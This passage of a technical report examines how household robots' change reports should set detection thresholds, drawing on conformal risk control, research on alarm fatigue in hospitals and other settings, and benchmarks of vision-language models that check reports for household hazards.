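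Two of the procedure's assumptions are poorly suited to a kitchen. The proof requires the scores of unchanged objects to be independent, but one lamp or one camera error can raise many of them together. FOCUS partly corrects for this by subtracting the shift shared by all the objects in a frame, and its F1 fell by 0.10 to 0.46 without that step. The procedure also counts a moved cup as a correct discovery, so it limits reports of phantom changes but not of trivial ones.

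### A limit for the whole report

Software that monitors a robot for signs of failure during a task usually limits false alarms per run, not per object. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) records the highest failure score in each of a set of successful runs and derives the threshold from those maxima, so that a new successful run sets off a false alarm with at most a chosen probability. *SAFE* (2025) provides the same kind of guarantee with a threshold that varies during the run. Both thresholds are calibrated only on successful runs, so they limit false alarms but not missed failures.

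A small correction for the number of calibration runs turns an approximate limit on false alarms into a guaranteed one. Suppose a developer has 20 successful runs and wants false alarms in at most 10% of new ones. The conformal rule, which includes the correction, sets the threshold at the 19th-lowest of the runs' maximum scores. A new run is equally likely to take any of 21 places in the ranking, and two of them lie above that threshold, so the expected false-alarm rate is 2/21, or 9.5%. Without the correction, the threshold would be the 18th-lowest maximum, which 90% of the 20 runs stay at or below, but the expected rate for new runs would be 3/21, or 14%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits the correction and describes its error level as approximate for that reason. With hundreds of calibration runs, the difference would hardly matter.

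The same idea would work for change reports, though none of these papers tries it. A developer could make 19 pairs of scans of unchanged rooms and use the highest change score from any pair as the threshold. On average, at most 5% of reports on unchanged rooms would then contain any phantom. But a high score from a mirror or a glossy oven door would set the threshold for the whole house. Under the bell-curve assumption, with 200 independent objects, the kitchen detector would list only about 29% of real changes.

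### Averages over calibration sets and kinds of hazard

A conformal limit of 5% holds on average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, but the error rate from any single set may be higher or lower. Bates and colleagues give the exact distribution of this rate for false positives, and the same formula applies to misses. If a developer sets the threshold at the lowest score among 19 hazards, the true miss rate averages 5%, but it has a 38% chance of exceeding 5% and a 14% chance of exceeding 10%. With 100 hazards and four permitted misses, the chance of exceeding 10% falls to about 2%. For 95% confidence in a 5% limit, the developer needs about 60 hazards with no misses, as in the earlier calculation, which is about three times the conformal minimum of 19.

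Bates and colleagues also give adjusted p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. The adjustment raises the p-values, which makes the system less sensitive. With 1,000 calibration points, for example, 0.025 becomes about 0.038.

The limit also applies only to the average across kinds of hazard. In Sandireddy's test, both detectors met the overall 5% limit, but they missed 8% to 9% of the images that showed only smoke, often the first sign of a fire. Images with both fire and smoke were so easy to detect that they brought the overall miss rate within the limit. Suppose that in a home, 90 of 100 hazards are open cupboards and ten are lit burners. A robot that misses 2% of the cupboards and 30% of the burners has an overall miss rate of 4.8%, which is within the limit.

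Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to apply several limits at once by calibrating a threshold for each and using the most permissive one. For example, a developer could allow 10% of cupboards to go unlisted but only 1% of burners. The developer would need at least 99 calibration examples of burners, and the robot would list more objects of every kind unless it applied the burner threshold only to burners.

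### A home unlike the calibration homes

Exchangeability fails when the new home differs from the ones where the developer collected hazards. Taylor and colleagues calibrated a general-purpose object detector on street images from clear days, with a limit of 20% on missed objects. At night, the detector missed 28% to 36%. Recalibrating on night images brought misses back within the limit but led to 43 to 117 false alarms per image, since recalibration adjusts only the threshold and doesn't improve the detector's ability to recognize objects in the dark.

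Even small differences between the calibration cases and the new case can make the guarantee useless. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the limit grows by B times the sum, over all calibration cases, of the total variation distance between each case's distribution and that of the new case. Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With 100 calibration hazards and a gap of just one percentage point each, the sum adds 100 points, so a 5% limit on misses becomes a meaningless 105%. The real miss rate may still be acceptable, but it is no longer guaranteed. Weighting the calibration cases can restore the guarantee if a developer knows how much more common each kind of scene is in the new setting, but nobody knows this for a stranger's kitchen.

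Robot researchers face the same difficulty. *SAFECAST* (2026) observes that developers generally calibrate failure thresholds under the original conditions, and studies how to keep detection robust when those conditions change.

A limit on false alarms is easier to set for each home than a limit on misses. A robot can replay its first tour of a home to set a false-alarm threshold that reflects the mirrors and clutter there, though not later changes in lighting. Setting a threshold for misses in the same way would require each family to leave out at least 19 hazards for the robot to find.

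### Hazards that never became candidates

Conformal risk control also requires the loss to fall within the limit at the most permissive threshold. A change report fails this condition if the robot never recorded some hazards as candidates, because listing every candidate would still omit them.

Sandireddy's worst misses were some small or distant fires and faint plumes for which the detector proposed no region at all, even at a confidence of 0.001. The few cases like this explain much of the drawback of a strict limit on misses, since the threshold has to drop almost to zero to catch the faint ones that do have a score. In an earlier study of railway signals, which Taylor and colleagues review, two of the three detectors could not meet the limit at all because they detected nothing in some images.

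A guarantee covers such hazards only if the developer counts undetected objects as errors. Some conformal methods for object detection guarantee accurate outlines or labels only for objects that the detector has already found. In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) first calibrate the confidence threshold, counting undetected objects as errors, and then calibrate the outlines and labels.

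In a change report, the miss rate among hazards that received a score can be far lower than the rate among all hazards. SceneDiff's candidates cover about three quarters of the changed objects in Xie and colleagues' main test. Suppose they cover the same share of hazards. A developer who calibrates only on scored hazards could correctly claim to miss at most 5% of them, while the robot omits 1 − 0.75 × 0.95, or about 29%, of all hazards. If the developer includes the unscored hazards and counts each as a miss, a set of 100 hazards would contain about 25 misses at every threshold. The 5% limit permits only four, so the calibration would fail, and the developer would know to improve the robot's sensing before adjusting its threshold.

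## What do false and trivial alarms do to the people who receive them?

The threshold determines what a report lists, but listing a lit burner helps only if somebody turns it off. People who receive many alarms that need no response often answer later ones more slowly or not at all. Hospitals call this alarm fatigue, though the behaviour has at least four possible causes and only one resembles ordinary fatigue.

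### Four reasons for a slow response

Desensitisation is a loss of reaction through repetition. A beep that startled a nurse in her first week barely registers in her tenth, whatever it means. Inference is expecting an alarm to be false because earlier ones were, which can be quite sensible after fifty false alarms in a row. Overload occurs when alarms arrive faster than a person can assess them, so that some would go unanswered even if all were genuine. Competing work can keep a nurse from responding to an alarm she has heard and understood, for example when she is giving another patient an injection.

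| Explanation | What weakens the response | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Desensitisation | The number of alarms heard so far, true or false | People are slow even with alarms they know to be reliable, and recover after a break |
| Inference | The share of past alarms that needed no response | People stay fast with the kinds of alarm that are usually genuine, and speed up when they learn that the system has improved |
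| Overload | The number of alarms arriving together | Responses recover as soon as the burst ends |
| Competing work | Other tasks | People are slow even when alarms are few and reliable |

An experiment can separate these causes by changing the number of alarms without changing their reliability. Suppose one group of residents gets reports with two hazards among ten entries, and another gets reports with ten hazards among fifty. If inference were the only cause, both groups would take equal care over each entry, because a fifth of the entries are hazardous in both. If desensitisation or overload were also at work, the group with the longer reports would take less care. Outside the laboratory, reliability usually falls as the number of alarms rises, because most of the extra alarms are false or trivial.

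### How volunteers treat unreliable alarms

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the loss of credibility after false alarms in his book *Cry Wolf* (1984). He threatened volunteers with an electric shock. In one version, three successive warnings led up to the shock, and participants had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who did so acted right after the first warning, and Breznitz designed his next experiment to control the timing of that decision. He distinguished the effect of false alarms on fear from their effect on protective behaviour. The distinction matters for change reports too, because a resident may feel nothing on reading "burner on" for the tenth time and still go and check.

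Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, started from the same base-rate problem that Axelsson described for intrusion detectors. They found that people responded more slowly to warnings when a low share of them were true.

How often people respond also depends on the share of alarms that are true. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), 138 students did a demanding hand-eye task while cockpit alarms interrupted them, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the reliability, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% or so answered all of the alarms or none.

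Matching, or answering alarms at the rate they are true, is usually a poor strategy. If a quarter of the alarms are true and nothing distinguishes them from the false ones, a person who answers a quarter at random catches only a quarter of the emergencies. Under the expected-cost rule, that person should answer every alarm if a missed emergency is more than three times as bad as a needless response, and none if it is less. When 75% of alarms are true and both errors are equally bad, someone who always responds is right 75% of the time, while someone who matches is right 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Someone who applied the rule perfectly would therefore have behaved like the minority of students who did not match. The students learned how reliable the alarms were but used that knowledge badly. Bliss and colleagues also varied the alarms' urgency, so the students may have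 chosen which ones to answer instead of responding at random.

In the invented kitchen, a resident who matched in this way would check about one entry in 411, almost the same as ignoring the report. But a written entry gives more information than a buzzer does, because "burner on" and "cup moved" clearly differ in importance.

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked participants to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. A decision aid recommended salting whenever the chance of freezing passed a set level, so its false alarms came from a threshold, as they do in a change report. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that participants for whom 38 of 56 salting recommendations were false followed the advice less often and trusted it less than those for whom 29 of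 45 were false, though the effect was moderate.

Subtraction gives 18 correct warnings for the more cautious aid and 16 for the other, so the more cautious aid added two correct warnings and nine false alarms. The share of warnings that were false rose only from 64% to 68%. Few people could notice such a small change from experience, so the number of false alarms may matter as well as their share.

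### Acting on an alarm and trusting silence

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use warning systems, distinguishes compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means carrying on without checking when it is silent. A resident complies with a change report by going to the burner it lists, and relies on it by not inspecting the rest of the kitchen.

*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007) tested whether false alarms reduce only compliance and misses reduce only reliance. Thirty-two students tracked a target on a screen while monitoring a system with the help of an automated aid. An aid that tended to miss faults seemed to reduce only reliance, but one that tended to give false alarms reduced both and harmed overall performance more. A plausible reason is that a person who answers a false alarm sees the mistake at once,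 while a miss can pass unnoticed.

A developer who lowers a change report's threshold to avoid misses may therefore also weaken the resident's trust in what the report leaves out. The resident then checks the kitchen even when the report doesn't mention it, so the report saves no work. But the finding that false alarms do more damage concerns performance on a laboratory task, where a missed fault can't cause real harm such as a fire.

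Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, pooled 20 studies to find out how reliable an aid has to be. Below a reliability of about 70%, people did worse with the aid than without it. This figure is hard to use as a minimum standard for change reports because it is unclear which rate would have to reach 70%. When hazards are rare, different measures of reliability can give very different results. The robot in the invented kitchen judges about 95% of objects correctly, but only 0.24% of its entries are hazards.

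Lees and Lee found that random false alarms lowered drivers' trust and compliance, while unnecessary alarms with a visible cause did not. People may therefore lose more trust in a robot that reports changes that never happened than in one that reports real but trivial changes.

### Nurses on film

Most of the evidence from real work comes from hospitals, but there is less of it than the frequent talk of alarm fatigue suggests. Paine, Goel and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, found 24 observational studies of patient monitors. The share of alarms that required action ranged from under 1% to 36%. Nine of the studies dealt with nurses' responses to alarms, but only two compared response times across patients or periods with different numbers of alarms.

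In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) placed up to six cameras in each patient's room at a children's hospital and filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children over 210 hours. Reviewers then judged whether each alarm was valid (it correctly showed the patient's condition) and whether it was actionable (it was valid and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation).

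Better sensors could solve only part of the problem. In intensive care, 76% of alarms for clinical conditions were valid but only 13% were actionable. On the general ward, 39% were valid and 1% actionable. Even without false alarms, about five in six of the remaining alarms in intensive care, and 97% of those on the ward, would have needed no action. Trivial changes cause the same problem in the invented kitchen.

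Bonafide and colleagues measured how long the nurse took to enter the room or look in after a potentially critical alarm sounded while no clinician was in the room. For each of these alarms, they also counted the nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours. The last column of the table comes from a statistical model of the response times.

| Setting and earlier nonactionable alarms | Critical alarms studied | Median response, minutes | 90% answered within, minutes | Modelled response, minutes |
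|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 | 18.6 | 2.8 |
| Intensive care, 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 | 22.5 | 5.3 |
| Intensive care, 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 | 32.0 | 8.5 |
| Ward, 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 | 25.0 | 7.7 |
| Ward, 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 | 44.6 | 11.5 |
| Ward, 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 | 63.8 | 15.6 |

According to the model, response time triples in intensive care and doubles on the ward from the lowest to the highest exposure group. In the raw ward data, however, the median response time is shortest in the highest-exposure group. The difference lies in the slowest responses, with one alarm in ten going unanswered for more than an hour. The differences between the middle and highest groups were not statistically significant in either setting.

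These results fit all four explanations. Bonafide and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the children were. A nurse held up with another patient would be slow to reach this child, and a loose sensor would keep setting off alarms until she arrived, so a slow response could itself produce the high alarm count. A nurse who had checked a child repeatedly in the past two hours might also know that the child was well. All the alarms that sound during one absence end with the same visit, so the 27 alarms in the noisiest intensive care group may reflect only a few visits.

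The nurses also had little information, because most clinical alarms sent them a text message with the room number and the word "monitor" but nothing about what was wrong. A change report that read only "kitchen: change detected" would be just as uninformative.

In the other study in the review, by Voepel-Lewis and colleagues, nurses on an adult ward took 57.6 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms, compared with 45.4 seconds for those with the fewest. But Paine and colleagues report that the study found no link between response time and exposure to false alarms in particular. This suggests that the nurses did not slow down because they inferred that alarms were likely to be false. The evidence is thin, since the overall difference was about 12 seconds and only just statistically significant.

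### Can nurses tell which alarms matter?

*Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017) is a larger study by the Philadelphia group, large enough to draw inferences from. It used 551 hours of video of 100 children and 38 nurses on one unit. Fewer than 1% of alarms were actionable, and after statistical adjustment the typical response time was over 10 minutes. The hospital's summary, Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, gives an average response time of seven minutes, but under one minute for actionable alarms.

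Nurses numb to the sound would have been slow to respond to the actionable alarms too. Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* quotes Bonafide as saying that the nurses' "intuition was correct". It also quotes Azizeh Sowan and Charles Reed, who wrote a commentary on the study, as calling the overall response times "astonishing" for a leading children's hospital. Both reactions are reasonable. The one-minute average comes from only a few actionable alarms, and it could hide a much slower response to a single emergency.

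The factors associated with faster responses suggest several causes. Nurses responded faster when they had only one patient, which suggests that competing work slows them down. They were also faster when no relative was at the bedside, perhaps because they expected a relative to call them if something was wrong. Alarms for lethal heart rhythms got the fastest responses, as the inference explanation predicts. Responses slowed a little with each hour of the shift, which could be due to desensitisation or tiredness. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded faster than their colleagues, which fits both desensitisation and inference, since with experience people get used to a sound and also learn that it is usually harmless.

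*Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) gives more direct evidence because researchers asked nurses for their reasons. They followed nine nurses for 61 patient-hours and recorded 207 responses to alarms. The nurses heard 45 of these alarms from outside the patient's room and went to look in 15 cases. In the other 30, they most often said that the alarm had been brief or that something about the situation was reassuring, such as a relative or colleague in the room or a recent check on the patient. These nurses were using context to judge whether to respond, which a count of false alarms would not capture.

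Alarms can also go unanswered because nobody notices them. In the sessions with monitor data, the monitors recorded 483 alarms and the researchers recorded 175 responses. Twice, a nurse with several patients pointed out that she would not hear another patient's alarm from the room she was in.

In a Swedish study, *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from emergency departments at three hospitals over two months. Most were technical alarms, such as those for a loose electrode. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms on the monitor after a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones after 132 seconds. When there were 48 more alarms an hour, staff took about 10 seconds longer to confirm low-severity alarms, but less than half a second longer to confirm high-severity ones. Staff seem to have let the less important alarms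 wait when they were under pressure.

Part of the gap arises because staff have less reason to hurry to the monitor and confirm a low-severity alarm, which stops on its own if the patient's readings return to normal. Johansson and colleagues also had no data on which alarms were false.

The interviews with 20 staff members support more than one explanation for why people ignore alarms. A nurse compared the false alarms to "the boy who cried wolf", while others said they ignored alarms because they were busy. A doctor said people may not react because they think the alarm is somebody else's responsibility. A robot that sends the same report to every member of a family could create that problem at home.

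On-screen reminders for doctors are more like change reports than beeping monitors are, because doctors read them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians. The likelihood that a clinician would accept a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder during the same patient visit, and by 10% with each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. Workload itself had no clear effect. Responses to a newly introduced alert also didn't decline over time, as they would if clinicians were becoming desensitised. Clinicians seemed to be put off by having to sort through many messages at once, many of which they had already seen.

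### Air traffic controllers who didn't stop listening

Frequent false alarms don't always weaken the response. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts that warned controllers of aircraft on converging paths. About 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but Wickens and colleagues found no sign that the unanswered alerts were true ones or that these controllers responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

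A controller can check each alert against the aircraft on a radar screen. A nurse down the corridor can't see the patient, and a resident reading a change report at work can't see the stove. Including before-and-after pictures with each entry might give the resident a similar independent check, though the air traffic study doesn't test this. Another difference is that more than half of the controllers' alerts were true, whereas only 1% of ward alarms needed action.

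The drivers tested by Cummings and colleagues braked or swerved needlessly more often as false warnings increased. They had only moments to decide, and reacting to every warning may have been easier than judging each one. A false entry in a robot's change report may therefore cause someone to make a needless trip home, as well as to neglect a real hazard.

### Rare hazards are easy to overlook

A reader who trusts the robot can still miss a hazard on the list. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner and answer "nothing there" more readily.

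This could change the comparison between Systems A and B, the two invented robots. A listed 19 hazards, which made up 1.3% of its entries, and B listed 16, which made up 7.4%. Suppose readers missed 30% of A's hazards and 16% of B's, the miss rates for the nearest proportions in the image search. They would then notice 13.3 hazards from A and 13.4 from B, and A's advantage would disappear. The miss rates for written entries could well be much lower, since the word "burner" is easier to spot than a half-hidden tool in a picture. But if people read long lists even slightly less carefully than short ones, the gain from a lower threshold shrinks.

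### From alarms to change reports

None of the studies described here tested a change report, and few took place in homes. Those few show that households differ from hospitals, partly because residents can switch a device off. *Ionization and Photoelectric Smoke Alarms in Rural Alaskan Homes* (Fazzini, Perkins and Grossman, 2000) compared two kinds of smoke alarm over six months. One kind gave more than eight times as many false alarms as the other, and families disconnected it more often. A resident who mutes a robot's reports likewise loses every later warning, including those about hazards the robot detects well.

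Household attention can also recover. Bushfire CRC's *Psychological preparedness for bushfires* describes Brenda Mackie's doctoral research in fire-prone parts of Australia, where warning fatigue made people pay less attention to bushfire warnings. The fatigue was highest at the start of the fire season and fell as the season went on, which suggests that it doesn't simply build up with each warning. The danger may have seemed more real as the season progressed. If so, a household might read its next reports more carefully after a pan catches fire.

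A change report also differs from an alarm, so the four explanations don't apply to it equally. It arrives once, after the task, and doesn't beep, so desensitisation to a sound is hardly relevant. Competing work is less of an obstacle because the reader can finish it first, although a burner left on will stay lit in the meantime. Overload depends on how many changes the report lists. Inference probably matters most, because residents see many reports and soon learn how useful the entries usually are.

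The size of the effect remains unknown. The earlier figure of one percentage point of lost attention per added entry was invented. The closest measured equivalent, a 30% drop per reminder among the clinicians in Ancker's study, is far steeper. But those clinicians had only a few minutes with a patient in front of them, while a resident may read the report at home with more time and the kitchen close enough to check.

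## How well do automated checkers separate hazards from trivial changes?

A developer might set a low threshold, so that the robot reports almost every change, and have an automated checker filter the report before a person reads it. The checker isn't subject to alarm fatigue, so it can process a longer list. In the invented kitchen, lowering the threshold until the report caught 99% of hazards would lengthen it from 18.5 entries to 63, which is tiresome for a resident but short for a language model. The plan fails if the checker misses the burner or passes most of the 63 entries on to the resident.

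Recent hazard-recognition benchmarks test only indirectly how well automated checkers separate hazards from trivial changes. Like SafetyDetect, they measure how well a model recognises danger rather than how well it reads a list of changes.

### Three benchmarks with nearly the same name

*HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) had models inspect simulated rooms. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) showed models videos of household robots doing something dangerous. *HomeGuard* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave models a picture of a room and an instruction for a household task, and its test set is also called HomeSafe-Bench.

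| Benchmark | Hazardous cases | Safe cases | False alarms it can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | 1,000 inspections, 3,000 hazards | None | Wrong reports in rooms that also contain a hazard |
| Pu and colleagues | 438 videos | None | Warnings given before the danger begins |
| Lu and colleagues | 512 images | 272 images | Safe images flagged as unsafe |

Only the last of these can show how often a checker would alert a household when nothing is wrong. If one task in 20 leaves a hazard, nothing is wrong after the other 19.

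### Overlooked hazards

In Yao and colleagues' inspections, the model had a first-person view of the room and at most 20 steps in which to walk, turn, look up or down, or report a hazard. Each room held one to five hazards, such as paper beside a lit stove, an appliance in the sink or a knife on a TV stand. A report counted as correct only if it identified the right type of hazard and objects. One person did 50 of the inspections under the same rules.

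| Inspector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, 50 inspections | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 41.4% | 29.9% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.4% | 31.2% | 30.8% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 58.9% | 17.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 47.2% | 11.6% | 18.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained for the task | 58.3% | 37.1% | 45.3% |

Even the best off-the-shelf model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, missed seven in ten hazards and still made about 1.3 wrong reports per inspection. The models did best on objects on the floor. GPT-5.5, for example, found 57% of the trip hazards but only 9% of the fire hazards.

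Poor searching explains some of the misses. GPT-5.5 spent 58% of its actions turning on the spot, and its F1 fell by only 2.4 points when the researchers stopped it from walking. A downstream checker has an easier job because the report shows where to look. The way Yao and colleagues built the test suggests that this helps. They staged 3,042 possible hazards, gave GPT-5.5 ten views of each along with a description of the intended danger, and kept the 580 that it judged clear and convincing. When the same model had to find those hazards without the descriptions, it found less than a third of them. A report entry such as "paper added near the stove" is a weaker hint than those descriptions, because it names the object but not the danger.

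Results from *TSHA* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also suggest that judging a description is easier than finding hazards unaided. The paper tested 22 models on real and generated indoor scenes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the right description from four options 91% of the time, but scored 71 out of 100 for accuracy when it had to list the hazards itself. Most of the other models had a similar gap, though Gemini 2.5 Pro did better at listing (76) than at choosing (55%). Some of the difference is due to harder material, because the listing questions used videos and panoramas with several hazards at once.

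Their yes/no questions about whether a scene contains any hazard are closer to the decision a checker makes. But the main results give a single accuracy figure for these questions, which doesn't separate missed hazards from false alarms. Grades for free answers also need caution. After one small model was trained, GPT-4o's grades showed an improvement of 10.4 points, while human grades showed 2.4. Yao and colleagues and Lu and colleagues also used language models to judge whether an answer matched the true hazard.

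### Safe scenes flagged as dangerous

Lu and colleagues made their images by editing photographs of real rooms. For many of the unsafe scenes, they also made a safe version with the same instruction. "Heat the food in the microwave" is dangerous if the bowl inside is metal but harmless if it is ceramic, so a model that flags every microwave will fail on the safe version. They call the share of safe images that a model flags its oversafety rate. They also checked whether the model identified the right hazard, because a model can flag an unsafe scene for the wrong reason.

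The last two columns of the table show these rates applied to the average report from the invented kitchen, assuming a checker would treat the report's entries as it treated the images.

| Checker | Unsafe images flagged | Right hazard named | Safe images flagged | Entries left per report | Entries per hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 18.5 | 411 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88% | 39% | 55% | 10.2 | 258 |
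| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 61% | 25% | 4.7 | 119 |
| ThinkSafe | 44% | 24% | 15% | 2.8 | 143 |
| HomeGuard-8B | 91% | 75% | 13% | 2.5 | 60 |

GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Pro catch the same share of unsafe images, but GPT-4o-mini would send the resident more than twice as many entries. ThinkSafe, an earlier safeguard that Lu and colleagues ran on an open model, rarely flags a safe scene but misses more than half of the unsafe ones. Their own model, HomeGuard-8B, does best on every measure here. Even so, 59 of every 60 entries it sent the resident would be harmless.

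With a checker this good, a lower threshold is worthwhile. Suppose the robot lists 63 entries and catches 99% of hazards. HomeGuard-8B would forward about eight of those entries to the resident, who would still hear of 90% of all hazards (0.99 × 0.91). Without a checker, the resident would have to read 18.5 entries to hear of the same 90%. The threshold still matters, because if the robot listed all 200 objects, the checker would forward about 26 entries and the resident would hear of only one more percentage point of hazards.

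HomeGuard's figures probably overstate its performance, because its training images came from the same editing process as the test images. On two benchmarks by other groups, it flagged 25% and 31% of the safe cases (its oversafety rate). On the first benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro flagged only 11% of the safe cases and found more of the unsafe ones than HomeGuard did, so the ranking in the table may not hold in a real home.

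Pu and colleagues measured a different kind of false alarm: warnings that come too early. The models they tested processed each video in two-second windows and had to output either "safe" or the time the danger began. All 438 videos contain a hazard, so a program that always answered "dangerous" would have a perfect detection rate. Claude Opus 4.1 flagged 94% of the videos, but in 67% its warning came before the robot had begun to move towards any danger. InternVL3.5-8B, which had the best overall score for timing, warned too early in 54%.

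These premature warnings suggest that the models warn too readily, but they can't give a false-alarm rate for safe homes, because every video does turn dangerous and its opening seconds may already contain clues. The moment when danger begins is also partly a matter of judgment. Two people marking the same video placed it about 1.1 seconds apart on average before the researchers resolved the disagreements.

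### Dangerous objects in safe places

A checker has to tell a knife in the knife block from a knife at the edge of the worktop. In *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) report a failure to make this kind of distinction. While building LabHazVision, a set of 1,207 generated pictures of laboratories, 37% of them hazardous, they tried GPT-5.2 Pro as a judge of whether each picture matched its description. It treated a picture as hazardous if it showed a biohazard waste container, although such a container is dangerous only when improperly stored. GPT-5.2 Pro agreed with human reviewers on 21% of the pictures, compared with 63% for Gemini 3 Pro. The waste container is a single example, and Chakraborty and colleagues don't report how many of the disagreements had this cause.

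In a second, similar experiment, the researchers gave seven models a written list of the objects in each scene, with their condition and position. One version of the list also included labels for built-in dangers, such as "flammable" or "breakable", which apply whether or not anything has gone wrong. Qwen3-VL-8B found 95% of the hazardous scenes without the labels and 97% with them, but its precision dropped from 92% to 79%. Given the mix of scenes in the set, this implies it flagged roughly 5% of the safe scenes without the labels and 15% with them. Mistral Medium 3 and Llama 3.2 also became less precise, while LLaVA, the weakest model, found many more hazards with the labels than without.

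These results suggest that adding "sharp" to a change report, as a cautious developer might in "knife (sharp) moved", could triple a checker's false alarms. "Knife moved from the block to the edge of the worktop" would give the checker the information it needs, which is where the knife was and where it is now.

### Long lists and irrelevant entries

The lists in that experiment were short and correct because Chakraborty and colleagues had a language model list only the key objects, then had each picture drawn from its list. A robot's change report is longer and contains phantoms, so a closer comparison is the version in which the models had to write their own list from the picture before judging it.

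| What the model received | Qwen3-VL-8B precision | Qwen3-VL-8B recall | Mistral Medium 3 precision | Mistral Medium 3 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 98% | 52% | 99% | 44% |
| Picture, from which it wrote a list | 80% | 76% | 83% | 60% |
| Correct list, no picture | 92% | 95% | 88% | 97% |

Both models noticed more hazards when they wrote a list, but they also raised more false alarms, and their recall stayed far below what it was with a correct list. A checker that reads a flawed change report will probably also miss hazards and raise false alarms. The language model that Wu and colleagues compared with SceneDiff would be a poor choice for writing such a list, since most of the changes it named were false.

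Lu and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-4B without extra training and added the exact positions of the objects that mattered for the task to its instructions. The share of unsafe images it flagged rose from 67% to 85%, while the share of safe images it flagged fell from 29% to 23%. When they added general safety principles instead, it flagged more of both, 71% of unsafe images and 36% of safe ones. A short, accurate change report does much the same as the positions, which directed the model to the right objects. A report with 50 phantoms directs it to 50 places where nothing has changed.

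Giving a checker more input does not always make it worse. Pu and colleagues varied how many frames per second their system, HD-Guard, examined once it suspected danger. Its timing score, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 23.5 at one frame per second, 25.0 at five and 24.9 at ten. They attribute the drop at ten to redundant frames, but a difference of 0.1 is too small to support that.

These studies varied the quality of the input or the number of video frames, but not the length of a written list, so it is still unknown how much accuracy a checker would lose between 10 entries and 100. A developer could measure this by putting an entry for the same lit burner in reports of 10, 50 and 200 entries, near the top in some and near the bottom in others, and counting how often the checker picks it out.

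Asking about one entry at a time would avoid the problem, but it would be slow and would miss some hazards. Lu and colleagues' speed figures correspond to about 10 seconds per image for HomeGuard-8B and 40 seconds for the untrained Qwen3-VL-4B, so checking 63 entries would take about 10 minutes or 42 minutes, and a lit burner would stay on during that time. A checker that sees single entries would also miss dangers that arise from a combination of entries. For example, "towel moved" and "burner on" may each look harmless in a kitchen where somebody is cooking, but together they are dangerous if the towel is now beside the burner.

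### A fast screen and a slower check

A checker can save computation by running a fast model on everything and a slower one only on doubtful cases. HD-Guard does this on live video, using a fast model with 9 billion parameters to label each frame green, yellow or red. On green, the robot carries on and the system drops to one frame per second. Red stops the robot and sounds an alarm at once. Yellow raises the rate to five frames per second and sends the last few frames to a larger model, which describes the objects, works out how the robot is moving and then decides. If the fast model labels a frame red in the meantime, the alarm sounds without waiting for the larger model's answer.

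| System | Warned too early | Timing score | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model alone | 45% | 18.0 | 3.07 s |
| HD-Guard | 25% | 24.9 | 3.10 s |
| Qwen3-Omni, a single large model | Not given | 19.4 | 6.25 s |

The combination was almost as quick as the fast model alone and gave far fewer premature warnings. InternVL3.5-8B scored higher by itself, at 28.4, but gave twice as many premature warnings. HD-Guard flagged 87% of the videos, yet Pu and colleagues list 32% as missed, probably because they count warnings after the accident as misses.

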